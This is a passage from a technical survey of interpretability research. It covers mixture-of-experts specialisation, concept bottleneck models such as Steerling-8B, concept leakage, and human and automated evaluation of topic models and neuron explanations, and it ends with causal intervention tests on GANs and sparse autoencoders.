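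With artificial data, researchers know what the experts should learn. *Provably Learning Mixtures of Linear Experts* (2026) reports an experiment that fitted 16 experts to data from a known mixture. Without a penalty for uneven use, the effective number of experts in use was 6.09 when the true components were equally common and 3.82 when they were not, almost exactly the correct values. Adding a penalty could make training succeed less often, even when the true components were equally common. This makes sense if there are fewer true components than fitted experts, because all 16 can then be used equally only if some of them share a component.

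#### Can people name what the experts do?

Knowing that an expert receives a high share of the mathematical tokens doesn't tell us what it does with them. Several studies from 2026 tried to find out. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) first tested how well single hidden units could identify 58 concepts, such as parts of speech, in 12 models. Units inside experts did better than units in dense models, and the advantage grew as models used a smaller fraction of their experts for each token. The researchers attribute the advantage to this sparse routing, not to balance. Their method somewhat favors mixture-of-experts models, because it picks the best result from many experts and tests each one only on tokens the router has sent it.

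They then had a language model label hundreds of whole experts. They tested the labels by having the same model use them to pick out passages where each expert was active. Most labels scored above 0.8 out of 1. The experts often specialized in a narrow task, such as closing brackets in LaTeX (a typesetting language), rather than in a whole subject.

Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, trained sparse autoencoders on the outputs of three layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B. A layer's output is a weighted sum of its experts' outputs, so the researchers could calculate how much each expert contributed to each feature. In layer 30, the largest contributing expert supplied 51 per cent of a feature's activation on average, although the router's largest weight averaged only 23 per cent. About 62 per cent of the features had exactly one expert that regularly supplied a substantial share.

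A language model then described the features that each expert dominated. For one expert, 86.7 per cent of the descriptions concerned Java programming, compared with 1.9 per cent in a random sample from the other experts. Of the four experts tested this way, the one specialising in arithmetic and polynomials had the weakest result, with 59.1 per cent of descriptions fitting that theme, compared with 6.7 per cent in the random sample. Not every expert had a single theme; expert 72, for example, was labelled "coding algorithms and musculoskeletal fitness".

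*Seeing but Not Thinking* lists Qwen3 among the models that balance over the whole batch, so these nameable experts fit the findings of Qiu and colleagues. But Zhuo and colleagues studied only one model and left the comparison of balancing methods to future work. Without a copy of that model trained with micro-batch balancing, nobody can tell how many experts would have been nameable under either method.

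A whole expert may also be too large a unit to give a single name. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ranked the hidden units inside experts by how much they contributed to a layer's output on chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese text and code. Across six models, the top 6.25 per cent of units overlapped by 58 to 74 per cent between two samples of the same kind of text, but by 15 to 24 per cent between different kinds. The units for each kind of text were concentrated in certain experts, but those experts also contained units for other kinds.

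Both groups studied Qwen3-30B-A3B, and their results are compatible. Zhuo and colleagues found that 21 of the 128 experts in layer 30 mainly handled the form of the text, such as punctuation and document structure. A punctuation expert processes punctuation in medical text, code and chat, so it looks mixed when researchers sort text by subject, even though its function is easy to name.

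## Can a network be trained to use concepts that people have named?

Researchers had to name the experts in Qwen3 after training, and some experts had no good name. Researchers can instead choose named concepts first and train the network to use them. A concept bottleneck does this with a layer of units, each assigned to a concept labelled in the training data.

The original version, from 2020, was a classifier made of two functions. The first turns an input x into a list of concept activations c, and the second predicts the answer y from c (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*). For a photograph of a bird, c might record wing colour and beak shape, and y might be the species. Training uses one loss to match the activations to the concept labels and another to make the answers correct. If the second function is a weighted sum, a reader can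 see how much each concept added to the answer.

No list of concepts covers everything in a picture or a sentence, so concept bottleneck generative models, which Ismail, Adebayo and three co-authors introduced in 2024, add unlabeled units to represent what the named concepts leave out. An extra loss pushes the directions of these units to be perpendicular to those of the named ones. In 2025, Kulkarni and co-authors introduced a version for generators that are already trained.

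### Steerling-8B

Ismail and Adebayo also co-founded Guide Labs, which developed Steerling-8B, a language model with about 8 billion parameters. The results in this part and the next three come from Guide Labs itself.

In an ordinary language model, the last hidden state h goes straight to a final layer, which gives every possible token a score called a logit. Steerling-8B first rewrites h as a sum:

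h̄ = k̂ + û + ε.

The first term, k̂, is the sum of the learned directions of 33,732 named concepts, each multiplied by an activation between 0 and 1. The second, û, is the same kind of sum over 101,196 unlabelled units. The residual, ε, is h minus these two terms. Because the final layer is linear, each logit is exactly the sum of a named part, an unlabelled part and a residual part.

In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, the concept labels came from other language models. One model tagged 44 million short passages, producing 14 million distinct tags. Clustering, filtering and merging reduced the tags to a library of concepts, and a smaller model then labelled about 11 billion passages for training.

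A label shows that a concept occurs somewhere in a passage but not at which token. If kₜ is the concept's activation at token t, training compares the label with

1 − Πₜ (1 − kₜ),

the probability that the concept appears at least once. One confident token is enough to satisfy this loss. So is a faint activation everywhere, since 150 tokens at 0.02 each give about 0.95. The loss therefore doesn't force a concept to be active where a reader would look for it.

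Three other losses train the model to predict text, train û to supply the part of h that the correct concept labels would leave unexplained, and discourage linear correlation between k̂ and û.

### How much of the output passes through named concepts?

Suppose that for the token "goal" the named concept "football" contributes 1.6 to the logit, the unlabelled units 0.9 and the residual 0.5, for a total of 3.0. If the football unit had been inactive and h had stayed the same, the residual would have contributed 2.1 and the logit would still have been 3.0. The three terms always add up to h, so the final layer receives the same vector however the module divides it. An exact decomposition therefore doesn't by itself show that the concepts matter.

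The developers put pressure on the model to use the concept module by randomly removing the residual during training. They then measure concept contribution,

(|named| + |unlabelled|) / (|named| + |unlabelled| + |residual|),

where each term is a part of the logit. It is about 0.83 in the football example and averages 0.876 for Steerling-8B. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), the announcement of the model's release, gives a figure of over 84 per cent.

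Both figures combine named and unlabelled units, and the technical paper gives no separate figure for the named ones. If the named part were 0.1 and the unlabelled part 2.4, the football example would still score 0.83. This is a real possibility because û is trained to supply everything the labels leave out. The score also uses absolute values, so it can be high even when the named and unlabelled parts cancel. If they are +5 and −5 and the residual is +1, the score is 0.91, although the whole net logit comes from the residual.

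A more direct test is to remove part of the model. Guide Labs found that dropping the residual from the finished model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. But when it trained smaller models without any residual, accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing how a passage continues, levelled off at about 31 per cent instead of 36, so it kept the residual in Steerling-8B. Both experiments kept the unlabelled units, so they don't show what the named concepts could do alone.

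### Do people recognise the concepts?

The developers also tested whether people could recognise the concepts in the library. They sampled 100 concepts and listed the words that were unusually common in passages with each label. Nine people saw only these words, tried to name each concept and rated how clearly the words formed one. They found a recognisable concept in 55 per cent of cases and judged 17 per cent incoherent or noisy.

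In a second phase, eight people rated possible names for 34 of the concepts without knowing where the names came from. The library's names averaged 3.98 on a scale of 1 to 5, and names written by other participants averaged 3.50. Names of similar but wrong concepts averaged 2.72 or 2.08, depending on how the researchers chose them.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* acknowledges that the study validates the naming method, not every concept. It also notes that some concepts need expertise the participants may have lacked, and that participants judged names against word lists instead of the original passages. A larger limitation is that the study tested the library, which existed before the model. Participants did not see Steerling-8B's activations, so their ratings cannot show whether a unit called "football" responds to football.

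The developers scored the trained units automatically. They listed the tokens that each concept's direction favours most and had a language model rate how well these matched the concept's name. The average rating was 3.77 out of 5. This is a weaker check than a human one because they had used the same model to name the library's subject concepts.

### The cost in capability

Steerling-8B averages 51.6 on seven benchmarks. Six open models of similar size average about 58, ranging from 48.2 for LLaMA2 7B to 67.3 for OLMo 2 7B. Madsen and colleagues note that these models were trained with roughly 2 to 16 times as much computation as Steerling-8B. The models also differ in training data and design, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of the concepts.

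Paired comparisons are more informative. In *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025) trained models of several sizes with and without the concept module. They found that the learning curves nearly overlapped, and they describe the module's effect as a small, constant penalty. The 2026 paper reaches a similar conclusion from a larger set of models, although each of its trends is based on only four levels of computation. It does not include a version of Steerling-8B without the module, so the penalty at full size is an extrapolation.

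### When a unit carries more than its name

The main objection to concept bottlenecks is leakage, in which a unit carries information beyond the concept it is named for. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a classifier whose unit for "young" encoded the name of a basketball team, which helped the classifier predict "male". The unit can still detect young people accurately, so high accuracy on the concept labels does not rule out leakage.

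Graded activations make it easy for a unit to carry information other than the concept it is named for. Suppose a "sports" unit is at 0.8 for passages about men's matches and at 0.9 for passages about women's, when the correct label for both is 1. For a single token, using 0.8 instead of 0.9 raises the concept loss by only about 0.12 nats. If the difference helps the model predict "he" or "she", the prediction loss can easily fall by more than that. An explanation would then attribute the choice of pronoun to "sports" when it depended on gender.

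simulus, in *simulus shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raised a related worry about Steerling-8B. Training a model to produce activations that match labels could make it look interpretable without the named concepts having a causal effect on its decisions. A named unit does have a direct effect on the logits here, since its contribution is part of the sum. But that effect could be small, or it could come from something other than the named concept.

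*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* accepts the second possibility. It distinguishes causal faithfulness, which means correctly predicting what happens when a unit changes, from semantic faithfulness, which means correctly describing what the unit encodes. A unit for "sports" that also encodes gender can be causally faithful without being semantically faithful.

The developers' main defence is to replace the model's named activations with the correct labels during part of training. The final layer then receives 1 for both kinds of match, so it cannot learn to rely on the difference between 0.8 and 0.9. In small models, continuing to do this half the time gave an alignment score of about 3.7 out of 5, while phasing it out early gave about 2.6 with no gain in capability. This is good evidence that the training method affects whether the units keep their meanings.

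But the developers phased out the replacement during the last 150 billion tokens of Steerling-8B's training, because correct labels are not available when people use the model. The alignment score did not fall, but it measures only which tokens a concept's direction favours, so it would not detect a pattern in the activations, such as values of 0.8 for men and 0.9 for women. The penalty on correlation between k̂ and û would not detect this pattern either, because it compares named units with unlabelled ones, not with their own labels.

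### Measuring leakage

One measure compares each predicted concept with its true value. *CBM-Bench* (2026) defines the leakage of concept i as

max(0, [I(cᵢ, y) − I(cᵢ*, y)] / H(y)),

where cᵢ is the predicted concept, cᵢ* is the true one, y is the answer and H(y) is its entropy. I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Suppose the answer is "he" or "she" with equal probability and the true sports label reveals nothing about which. If the unit's exact activation always reveals the pronoun, the leakage is 1. If it reveals no more than the label does, the leakage is 0.

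A low leakage score can be misleading, because a model can get one by not using its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports leakage of 0.052 for an ordinary concept bottleneck, 0.108 for a probabilistic version and 0.002 for a third design, ECBM. ECBM scores near zero because it predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) calls routes that skip the concepts bypasses or side channels. Steerling-8B has two, the unlabelled units and the residual, so a leakage score for its named units would need to come with a measure of how much the model uses those units.

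Another test, used in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), replaces an image classifier's predicted concepts with their true values. If the classifier uses what the concepts mean, its accuracy should rise or stay the same. Accuracy falls if the classifier relies on extra information in the predictions, known as leakage, because the true values don't contain it. The paper also retrains the classifier on shuffled concepts, after which its accuracy should be no better than chance. The paper's new model showed no sign of leakage in either test.

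One can also test for leakage by keeping only the concepts that should be irrelevant to the answer. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question* ranks concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the answer, adds them in that order, and counts it as leakage if the learned versions predict the answer better than the true ones.

These tests are harder to apply to a language model, which has tens of thousands of possible next tokens and only machine-made concept labels. The estimates may also be unreliable. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, found that the number of concepts strongly influenced leakage and that their measure's stability depended on the classifier used to compute it. They worked mostly with small artificial datasets.

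One design described in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) rounds every activation to 0 or 1. This would prevent the sports unit from outputting distinct values such as 0.8 and 0.9, but a unit could still respond to the wrong thing. *When Do Language-Grounded Explanations Help?* (2026) describes a classifier that looks for pain in sheep's faces. In a sample of test images, it labelled six of eleven noses "extended-V", although human annotators had marked all six as "shallow-U". Each time, the label counted towards the correct-looking conclusion that the sheep was not in pain. The unit had learned some useful visual sign of a pain-free sheep other than the nose shape it was named after.

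The sheep researchers found this mistake because they had images in which the unit didn't match the human label. For Steerling-8B, a comparable test could use passages about women that don't mention sport and passages about sport that don't mention anyone's gender. Rare concepts would be a good place to start, since the sheep researchers attribute the mistake to having too few examples of some nose shapes. Guide Labs' technical paper reports no leakage test of any of these kinds.

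### Tests of Steerling-8B

The developers have evidence that the named directions can change what the model writes. They added a concept's direction to the hidden states and had a language model score the text from 0 to 2 for how strongly it expressed the concept. Across 72 random concepts, the score rose from 0.03 to 1.07, compared with 0.91 when they described the concept in the prompt instead. The steered text was much less fluent than the prompted text. Further training raised the steering score to 1.25, partly by teaching the model to respond to added directions. Adebayo (2024), in *Interpretable Intelligence*, a company post updated in March 2026, reports that suppressing the relevant concepts reduced harmful outputs from 80 to 29 per cent.

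These experiments show that the directions are useful for controlling the network, but not how much the concepts contribute when nobody intervenes or whether their activations carry extra information.

Independent evidence is scarce. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) used Steerling-8B's concept contributions to study why examples in a prompt made the model's answers to health questions more overconfident. The contributions that changed most came from procedural and generic reasoning concepts, not medical ones. This could be a real insight into the model, but the experiment did not test whether the concept names are accurate.

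Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tried to correct Steerling-8B's mistakes in medical triage. Of 132 dangerous cases written by a doctor, the model had detected 47 and missed 85. For each case, the researchers picked the 20 concepts most associated with that type of danger, based on how their activations differed between detected and missed cases, and set them to various levels. The best setting, which switched the concepts off, corrected 17 of the 85 misses but made the model miss 25 of the 47 cases it had detected. Switching off random concepts corrected 26 misses and caused 29 new ones, and the difference between the two was not statistically significant.

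This is evidence that editing named concepts does not reliably fix errors, but it is weak evidence of leakage. The researchers chose concepts by their activations instead of their names, and the model was already poor at the task. Across all 400 cases, it flagged 35 per cent of the dangerous ones and about 31 per cent of the harmless ones, so there may have been little medical judgement for any concept to control.

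## Can people use what the model has learned?

Asking people whether a concept's name looks right, as Guide Labs did, measures their opinions. A more demanding test is to give people a task that should be easier for someone who understands the model, and measure how well they do. Most of these tasks apply the prediction standard described earlier, because success depends on anticipating what the model will do.

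### Finding the word that doesn't belong

An early test of this kind concerned topic models, which are generative models of text. Each topic is a probability distribution over words, and each document mixes several topics in its own proportions. To generate a word, the model draws a topic from the document's mixture and then a word from that topic. Early topic models were not neural networks, but people already treated their topics as readable latents, often based on a few good examples.

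Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues tested this assumption in *Reading Tea Leaves* (2009). Their word-intrusion task combines the five most probable words in a topic with an "intruder", a word that is improbable in that topic but probable in another. Participants see the six words in random order and pick the one that doesn't belong. In "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow", most people pick "apple". If a topic has no clear theme, people have to guess, and they find the intruder about one time in six. In a second task, topic intrusion, participants see the beginning of a document and four topics, and pick the topic that doesn't belong with the document.

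The researchers fitted three kinds of topic model, with 50, 100 or 150 topics, to 8,447 New York Times articles and 10,000 Wikipedia articles. Eight workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, did each set of ten tasks. One topic from the Times articles included "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis". Seven of the eight workers chose "taxis" as the intruder, although it was one of the topic's most probable words.

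Chang and colleagues also measured how well each model predicted the fifth of the documents held out of training. The correlated topic model, which allows for topics that tend to occur together, generally predicted best. With 150 topics on Wikipedia, it gave each word about 4 per cent more probability than latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), a simpler model. But people generally did worst with the correlated model's topics on both tasks. Intruders also tended to be harder to find in the topics of models with higher likelihood.

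These results show that likelihood is a poor substitute for testing topics on people. They are weaker evidence that better prediction makes topics less readable, because there were only nine models for each collection. The test may also have been harder for the correlated model, since Chang and colleagues point out that its intruders could come from a closely related topic.

### The scores that replaced human judges

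Human tests are slow and expensive, so researchers looked for an automatic score that agreed with them. The usual choice became normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI), which measures how often a topic's top words occur near one another in a large body of text. For two words a and b, it is

log[P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] / (−log P(a, b)),

where P(a, b) is the probability that both occur in the same short stretch of text. If each word appears in 1 per cent of stretches and both appear in 0.5 per cent, the score is about 0.74. If they met only by chance, it would be 0.

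Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2021), in *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?*, reviewed 40 papers that claimed neural networks produced more coherent topics. None had tested the topics systematically on people. The researchers then compared LDA with two neural topic models, asking at least 15 people about each topic. One of the neural models, a VAE, scored clearly higher on NPMI, an automatic measure of coherence. People were better at spotting words that didn't belong in the VAE's topics, but they rated LDA's topics higher. When the researchers simulated many such comparisons, about a fifth of the differences found with even the best automatic score did not appear in human judgements.

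Specialised vocabulary explains part of the disagreement. Participants were familiar with the words in over 90 per cent of cases for LDA but only about 70 per cent for the VAE. Rare technical terms can score highly on NPMI because they nearly always appear together.

Word intrusion can also give a sensible topic a low score. One LDA topic included "bedroom", "bath", "taxes" and "broker", which makes sense to anyone who knows the newspaper's property listings, but only 23 per cent of participants found its intruder. *Are Neural Topic Models Broken?* (2022) recommends evaluating topic models on the task people use them for, analysing the content of document collections.

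### Moving the latents by hand

Word intrusion works only when a latent comes with a list of words. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021) designed a task for any model that turns a few latents into something people can see. Participants see a target produced by the model and a second example produced from different latents. They must make the second example match the target by adjusting one control per latent, usually a slider, and the example changes as they do so.

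The researchers used three datasets:

- dSprites, images of simple shapes that vary in shape, size, rotation, and horizontal and vertical position;
- Sinelines, curves that add a straight line to a wave, with five factors such as slope and frequency;
- MNIST, images of handwritten digits, for which nobody has a complete list of true factors.

On the first two, they compared three models with five latents each: one that used the true factors as its latents, a VAE, and a plain autoencoder, which resembles a VAE but has no prior to organise its latents. On MNIST, they replaced the true-factor model with three models meant to separate factors: InfoGAN, a GAN whose training encourages it to separate the digit from its style; the β-TCVAE, a VAE with a penalty on dependence among latents; and a semi-supervised β-TCVAE, which uses labels to give the digit its own control.

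For dSprites and Sinelines, 90 Mechanical Turk workers each did one type of task on one dataset with all three models, so each combination of task and dataset had 15 people. Another 105 workers reconstructed MNIST digits, with 15 people for each of seven models. Three students in a pilot study and ten in a later MNIST study described their thinking aloud as they worked.

A reconstruction counted as complete when it overlapped the target by 90 per cent, or 75 per cent on MNIST. Participants could skip a problem after 30 seconds, or 45 on MNIST. The researchers recorded the completion rate, the time taken, how far the sliders moved, the accumulated error and how difficult participants found the task. The table shows results for models with five latents.

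| Data | Model | Completed (%) | Difficulty (1–7) |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| dSprites | Autoencoder | 15 | 6.9 |
| dSprites | VAE | 51 | 6.2 |
| dSprites | True factors | 75 | 4.2 |
| Sinelines | Autoencoder | 34 | 5.9 |
| Sinelines | VAE | 63 | 4.1 |
| Sinelines | True factors | 83 | 4.0 |
| MNIST | Autoencoder | 38 | 5.6 |
| MNIST | VAE | 40 | 5.9 |
| MNIST | InfoGAN | 51 | 5.7 |
| MNIST | β-TCVAE | 62 | 5.0 |
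| MNIST | Semi-supervised β-TCVAE | 73 | 3.4 |

On dSprites and Sinelines, the completion rates rank the models in the same order as standard measures of disentanglement. The gap between the autoencoder and the true factors remained significant after the researchers corrected for the 435 statistical tests. On MNIST, the autoencoder and the semi-supervised model differed significantly in accumulated error, but the difference in completion rates was not significant after the correction.

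#### Why an earlier kind of task failed

Ross and colleagues also tried a task modelled on earlier interpretability tests. Participants saw one example and had to say whether a hidden latent was low, medium or high, using pictures that showed how examples changed with that latent. This task did not clearly separate the models. In one version on Sinelines, participants answered 81 per cent of questions correctly for the autoencoder and 65 per cent for the true factors.

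The students' comments suggest why. They could match the example to the pictures by eye without working out what the latent meant. The autoencoder's "high" and "low" pictures sometimes varied so little that matching was trivial. With the true factors, some questions were nearly impossible, because a shape rotated almost a full turn looks the same as one barely rotated.

Sliders make this shortcut harder to use, because people can only finish by operating the model. The task also involves all the latents at once, so entanglement slows people down. Suppose the target rectangle is wider than the current one but equally tall. If height and width have separate latents, people only need to move one slider. With the mixed latents from the rotation argument, they have to raise one slider and lower the other by the same amount. This task could therefore distinguish two models with the same likelihood.

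Students who understood a latent often knew in advance which way to move its slider. When they didn't understand it, they tended to nudge the sliders one after another and watch the overlap score. One student said this took so little thought that they could hold a conversation at the same time.

People might also succeed by luck more often when a model can produce fewer different images. The β-TCVAE reproduced new digits less accurately than the autoencoder, which suggests that it had a smaller range of images. That might have helped people who were moving sliders at random. But people did better with the semi-supervised model than with the β-TCVAE, even though the semi-supervised model reproduced digits more accurately. On Sinelines, the true-factor model could produce every curve exactly and had the highest completion rate.

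The MNIST results are stronger evidence about labels than about unsupervised disentanglement. All ten students commented on being able to choose the digit directly in the semi-supervised model, and that control came from labels. With ten latents, completion stayed at 71 per cent for this model and 35 per cent for the autoencoder. The real gap may be larger, because the analysis excluded anyone who solved none of the seven problems, which left 88 per cent of the participants who used the semi-supervised model but only 42 per cent of those who used the autoencoder. Ross and colleagues did not test models with hundreds of latents, and they expect that so many sliders could overwhelm people.

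### Predicting a feature from its description

Language models have far too many internal features for people to test one by one. At OpenAI, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) handed both halves of the job to language models, in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. One model reads passages marked with the activations of a hidden unit and writes a short description. Another sees only the description and some passages, and predicts the unit's activation at every token. If aᵢ is the real activation at token i and bᵢ the predicted one, the score is their correlation,

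r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(bᵢ − b̄) / √[Σ(aᵢ − ā)² Σ(bᵢ − b̄)²],

where ā and b̄ are averages. A perfect prediction scores 1, and one unrelated to the activations scores about 0.

OpenAI published descriptions of all 307,200 such units in a version of GPT-2. Most descriptions scored poorly, but more than 1,000 scored at least 0.8. Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability* reports an average score of 0.147 in one layer.

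A description can score high even if it is too broad. Suppose a unit is active only on "Monday", its description is "days of the week", and 10 of 10,000 short passages mention Monday while 60 mention another day. If each passage counts as either active or inactive, the description correctly predicts activity in the 10 but wrongly predicts it in the 60, so its correlation with the unit over all the passages is about 0.38. The original method, however, tested the passages with the strongest activations together with some random ones. Ten Monday passages and ten random passages will usually include no other day of the week, and the description then scores 1. If one of the random passages mentions Tuesday, the score is still 0.90.

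*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) tested 18 scoring rules for this weakness. The researchers took the correct labels for each unit and added an equal number of false ones at random, which should lower the score. Correlation fell for 99.9 per cent of units when calculated over a uniform sample, but for only about 60 per cent when calculated over top and random examples.

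Human judges can make the same mistake if they see only the strongest examples, since every Monday passage mentions a day of the week. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, found this flaw in earlier studies of image networks and had people label a wider range of images. These raters were wrong about 13 per cent of the time. For a concept present in 10 of 10,000 images, that error rate would produce about 1,300 false positives, so the researchers had to choose images carefully and combine several people's answers.

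### Do automated scores agree with people?

Several recent studies report good agreement between people and language models on the same task. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, adapted the intrusion task to sparse autoencoders. The judge sees four passages that activate a feature and one that doesn't, and has to find the odd one out. People succeeded 65 per cent of the time on 56 features, compared with 20 per cent expected from guessing. Their scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 with those of Claude Sonnet 3.5, whose scores tended to be slightly lower. The human judges were the two researchers themselves, so the result may not hold for people without their experience.

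In *RouterInterp* (2026), two people and a language model judged 150 text examples against descriptions of when a mixture-of-experts model uses a particular expert. The language model agreed with the people about as often as they agreed with each other. In *C²R* (2026), three people repeated a language model's task for 30 features. Their individual predictions matched the model's 97.3 per cent of the time, but the correlation between the resulting scores was only 0.74. Disagreements on a few difficult examples can change which features score best.

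Agreement between judges doesn't show that the examples were a fair test. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored the same features repeatedly while changing one part of the procedure at a time. They measured reliability as the share of variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features, so 1 is perfect and 0 means that rescoring puts the features in an effectively random order. For features of Pythia-160M, correlation scores had a reliability of 0.86 when the researchers reworded the description, but about zero when they drew new examples from the same text. The average score barely changed, so reporting only averages would hide the problem.

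Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found a shortcut in "fuzzing", a cheaper test in which a judge decides whether the marked tokens in a passage fit the description. On Neuronpedia, a website that stores features and their scores, the software usually marked more tokens in the wrong examples than in the right ones. Given the number of marks in the wrong examples, a simple rule achieved a balanced accuracy of 96.9 per cent without using the description. Language models that read the description achieved 83.8 per cent. Descriptions can still matter in a better test, which uses ordinary passages without these cues. There, one judge's predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the activations when it received the right description, and 0.01 when it received another feature's.

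People also use shortcuts in interpretability tests. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) examined a popular test in which people study images that activate a feature strongly or weakly, then choose which of two new images activates it strongly. The researchers replaced the strong examples with images of middling activation, which carried almost no information. Participants still chose correctly 60 per cent of the time for one image classifier and 54 per cent for another, probably by ruling out whichever image resembled the weak examples. Subtracting these baselines from the original scores reversed the published ranking of the two networks.

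Colin and colleagues asked people to click where a feature would respond in a new image, or to describe the feature in their own words. Across the six image networks tested, people were most confident about DINOv2's features but least accurate at locating them. None of these networks generates images, but the result is a reason not to rely on people's own reports of understanding.

### Using a model without knowing how it works

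The slider task shows that people can control what a model produces, and it also tests whether the latents have any effect. But people can use a slider well without knowing how the model turns its value into an image. Ross and colleagues built the true-factor model for Sinelines as a one-line formula and the one for dSprites as a convolutional network, and people completed most of the problems with both. Someone who had mastered the rotation slider might think the network draws a shape and then turns it, and they could complete the task without finding out if the network worked differently.

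Automated descriptions support a narrower conclusion, because the standard score measures only how well a description predicts when a unit is active, without testing what happens when the unit is changed. OpenAI gives the example of a unit that responds to full stops. Later layers might use its activation to predict a capital letter or to help count sentences. The description "active on full stops" would score equally well in both cases, and only an experiment that changed the unit's activation could show which was true.

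## Does the claimed part do what it is said to do?

The most direct way to learn what a hidden unit does is to change it and see what happens to the output. Another way is to use an explanation of the network to predict outputs that nobody has looked at yet. Either test can show that a plausible explanation is wrong, but wrong explanations sometimes pass.

### Switching units off and on

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *GAN Dissection*, looked for the units that make a GAN draw particular objects. Each GAN generated one kind of scene, such as churches or kitchens. Each hidden unit produces a coarse map, with one activation for each area of the picture. The method finds the units that draw trees, for example, in four steps.

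1. Enlarge a unit's map to the size of the picture and mark the places where its activation exceeds a threshold. A separate network, trained to label objects in photographs, marks the pixels that show trees. The overlap score is the number of pixels that both mark, divided by the number that either marks. If the unit marks 100 pixels, the labelling network marks 120 and they share 60, the score is 60/160, or 0.375.
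2. Several units usually contribute to one object, so search for a small set that together has the largest effect on trees.
3. Set those units to zero, keep the rest of the layer the same and count the tree pixels that remain.
4. Set the same units to a fixed high value in chosen places and count the tree pixels that appear.

The average causal effect is the share of places that show trees with the units on, minus the share with the units off. If those shares are 0.7 and 0.1, the effect is 0.6, before adjusting for how common trees are.

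In a GAN that drew dining rooms, one unit's map overlapped with tables at a score of 0.34, although the tables differed in colour, shape and angle. About 30 more of that layer's 512 units matched tables or their parts. In a GAN that drew conference rooms, switching off 20 of 512 units removed most of the people, curtains or windows, depending on which 20 the researchers chose. The same test only made tables and chairs smaller or sparser. Windows were also hard to remove from bedrooms. Bau and colleagues suggest that the GAN had learned that a bedroom must have a window. But more than 20 units may help to draw bedroom windows, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

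More surprisingly, switching on the same 20 door units at the same fixed value produced doors whose size, material and style suited each building. The units worked best where there was already a window or some brickwork, and produced nothing in the sky or on a tree. Later layers must therefore take the surroundings into account, so "these units draw doors" is only part of the explanation.

The researchers also repaired a GAN by switching off 20 units that were most active in pictures with ugly distortions. Picking out the units took about ten minutes. In 10,000 images where these units were highly active, switching them off reduced the Fréchet inception distance from 43.16 to 27.14, where lower is better. Switching off 20 random units left it at 43.17. People judged the repaired picture more realistic than the original 72.4 per cent of the time, compared with 49.9 per cent for the random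 units. Since switching off random units made almost no difference, this is strong evidence that the chosen units caused the distortions. The improvement would probably be smaller on ordinary samples, because the researchers selected the images in which these units were most active.

Researchers can run similar tests on diffusion models, but they must choose the noise levels at which to intervene, because the network runs many times for each picture. Kong and colleagues did this with Stable Diffusion, but the perceptual distance they reported measures only how much a picture changed, not whether the intended part changed. Removing a cat's eyes and blurring the wall behind it could give the same score. Counting the pixels of a named object, as Bau and colleagues did, is a better test of a claim about what a feature does.

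### Separate features with shared effects

A feature can affect the concept it is named for and also affect several others. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From Isolation to Entanglement* with about 382,000 sentences generated from an artificial grammar. They controlled each sentence's voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). They could also make two properties, such as science and positive sentiment, occur together more often. They ran the sentences through two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and trained several kinds of sparse autoencoder on the resulting activations.

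Judged by correlation, the features looked well separated. Most of them predicted only one concept, although it generally took about ten features to capture a concept fully. Mueller and colleagues then chose the feature that correlated best with each concept value, such as "past tense", and set it to five times its highest activation in the training data. Probes on the model's last layer measured how this changed the log-odds of every concept value. The researchers defined selectivity as

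effect on the intended value / total effect on the values of other concepts.

Average selectivity ranged from 0.25 to 0.84, depending on the model, the type of autoencoder and how strongly the concepts were correlated in training. At 0.25, the unintended effects add up to four times the intended one. A feature tied to tense could affect up to nine other values, and if it affected all nine, each unintended effect would average a little under half the size of the intended one.

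The researchers also tested whether the features interfered with one another by changing two at once and comparing the result with the sum of their separate effects. The sum predicted the joint effect almost perfectly, with an R² of at least 0.98. Features can have additive effects without being selective, as the mixed latents in the earlier rectangle example show. Changing both latents gives exactly the sum of the two separate changes, but neither latent changes only the height.

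These experiments used only four concepts and simple sentences. Setting a feature to five times its normal maximum may also push the model into states it never reaches on its own, and a smaller change might be more selective. Even so, good correlation scores clearly failed to predict what the intervention would do in these experiments.

### Matching the claim to the evidence

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that interpretability researchers often describe weaker evidence in terms that suit stronger evidence. They use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder, whose three rungs are association (what occurs together), intervention (what happens when someone changes something) and counterfactuals (what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different). Their main example is a language model that refuses harmful requests.

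| Evidence | Claim it supports | Claim that goes too far |
|---|---|---|
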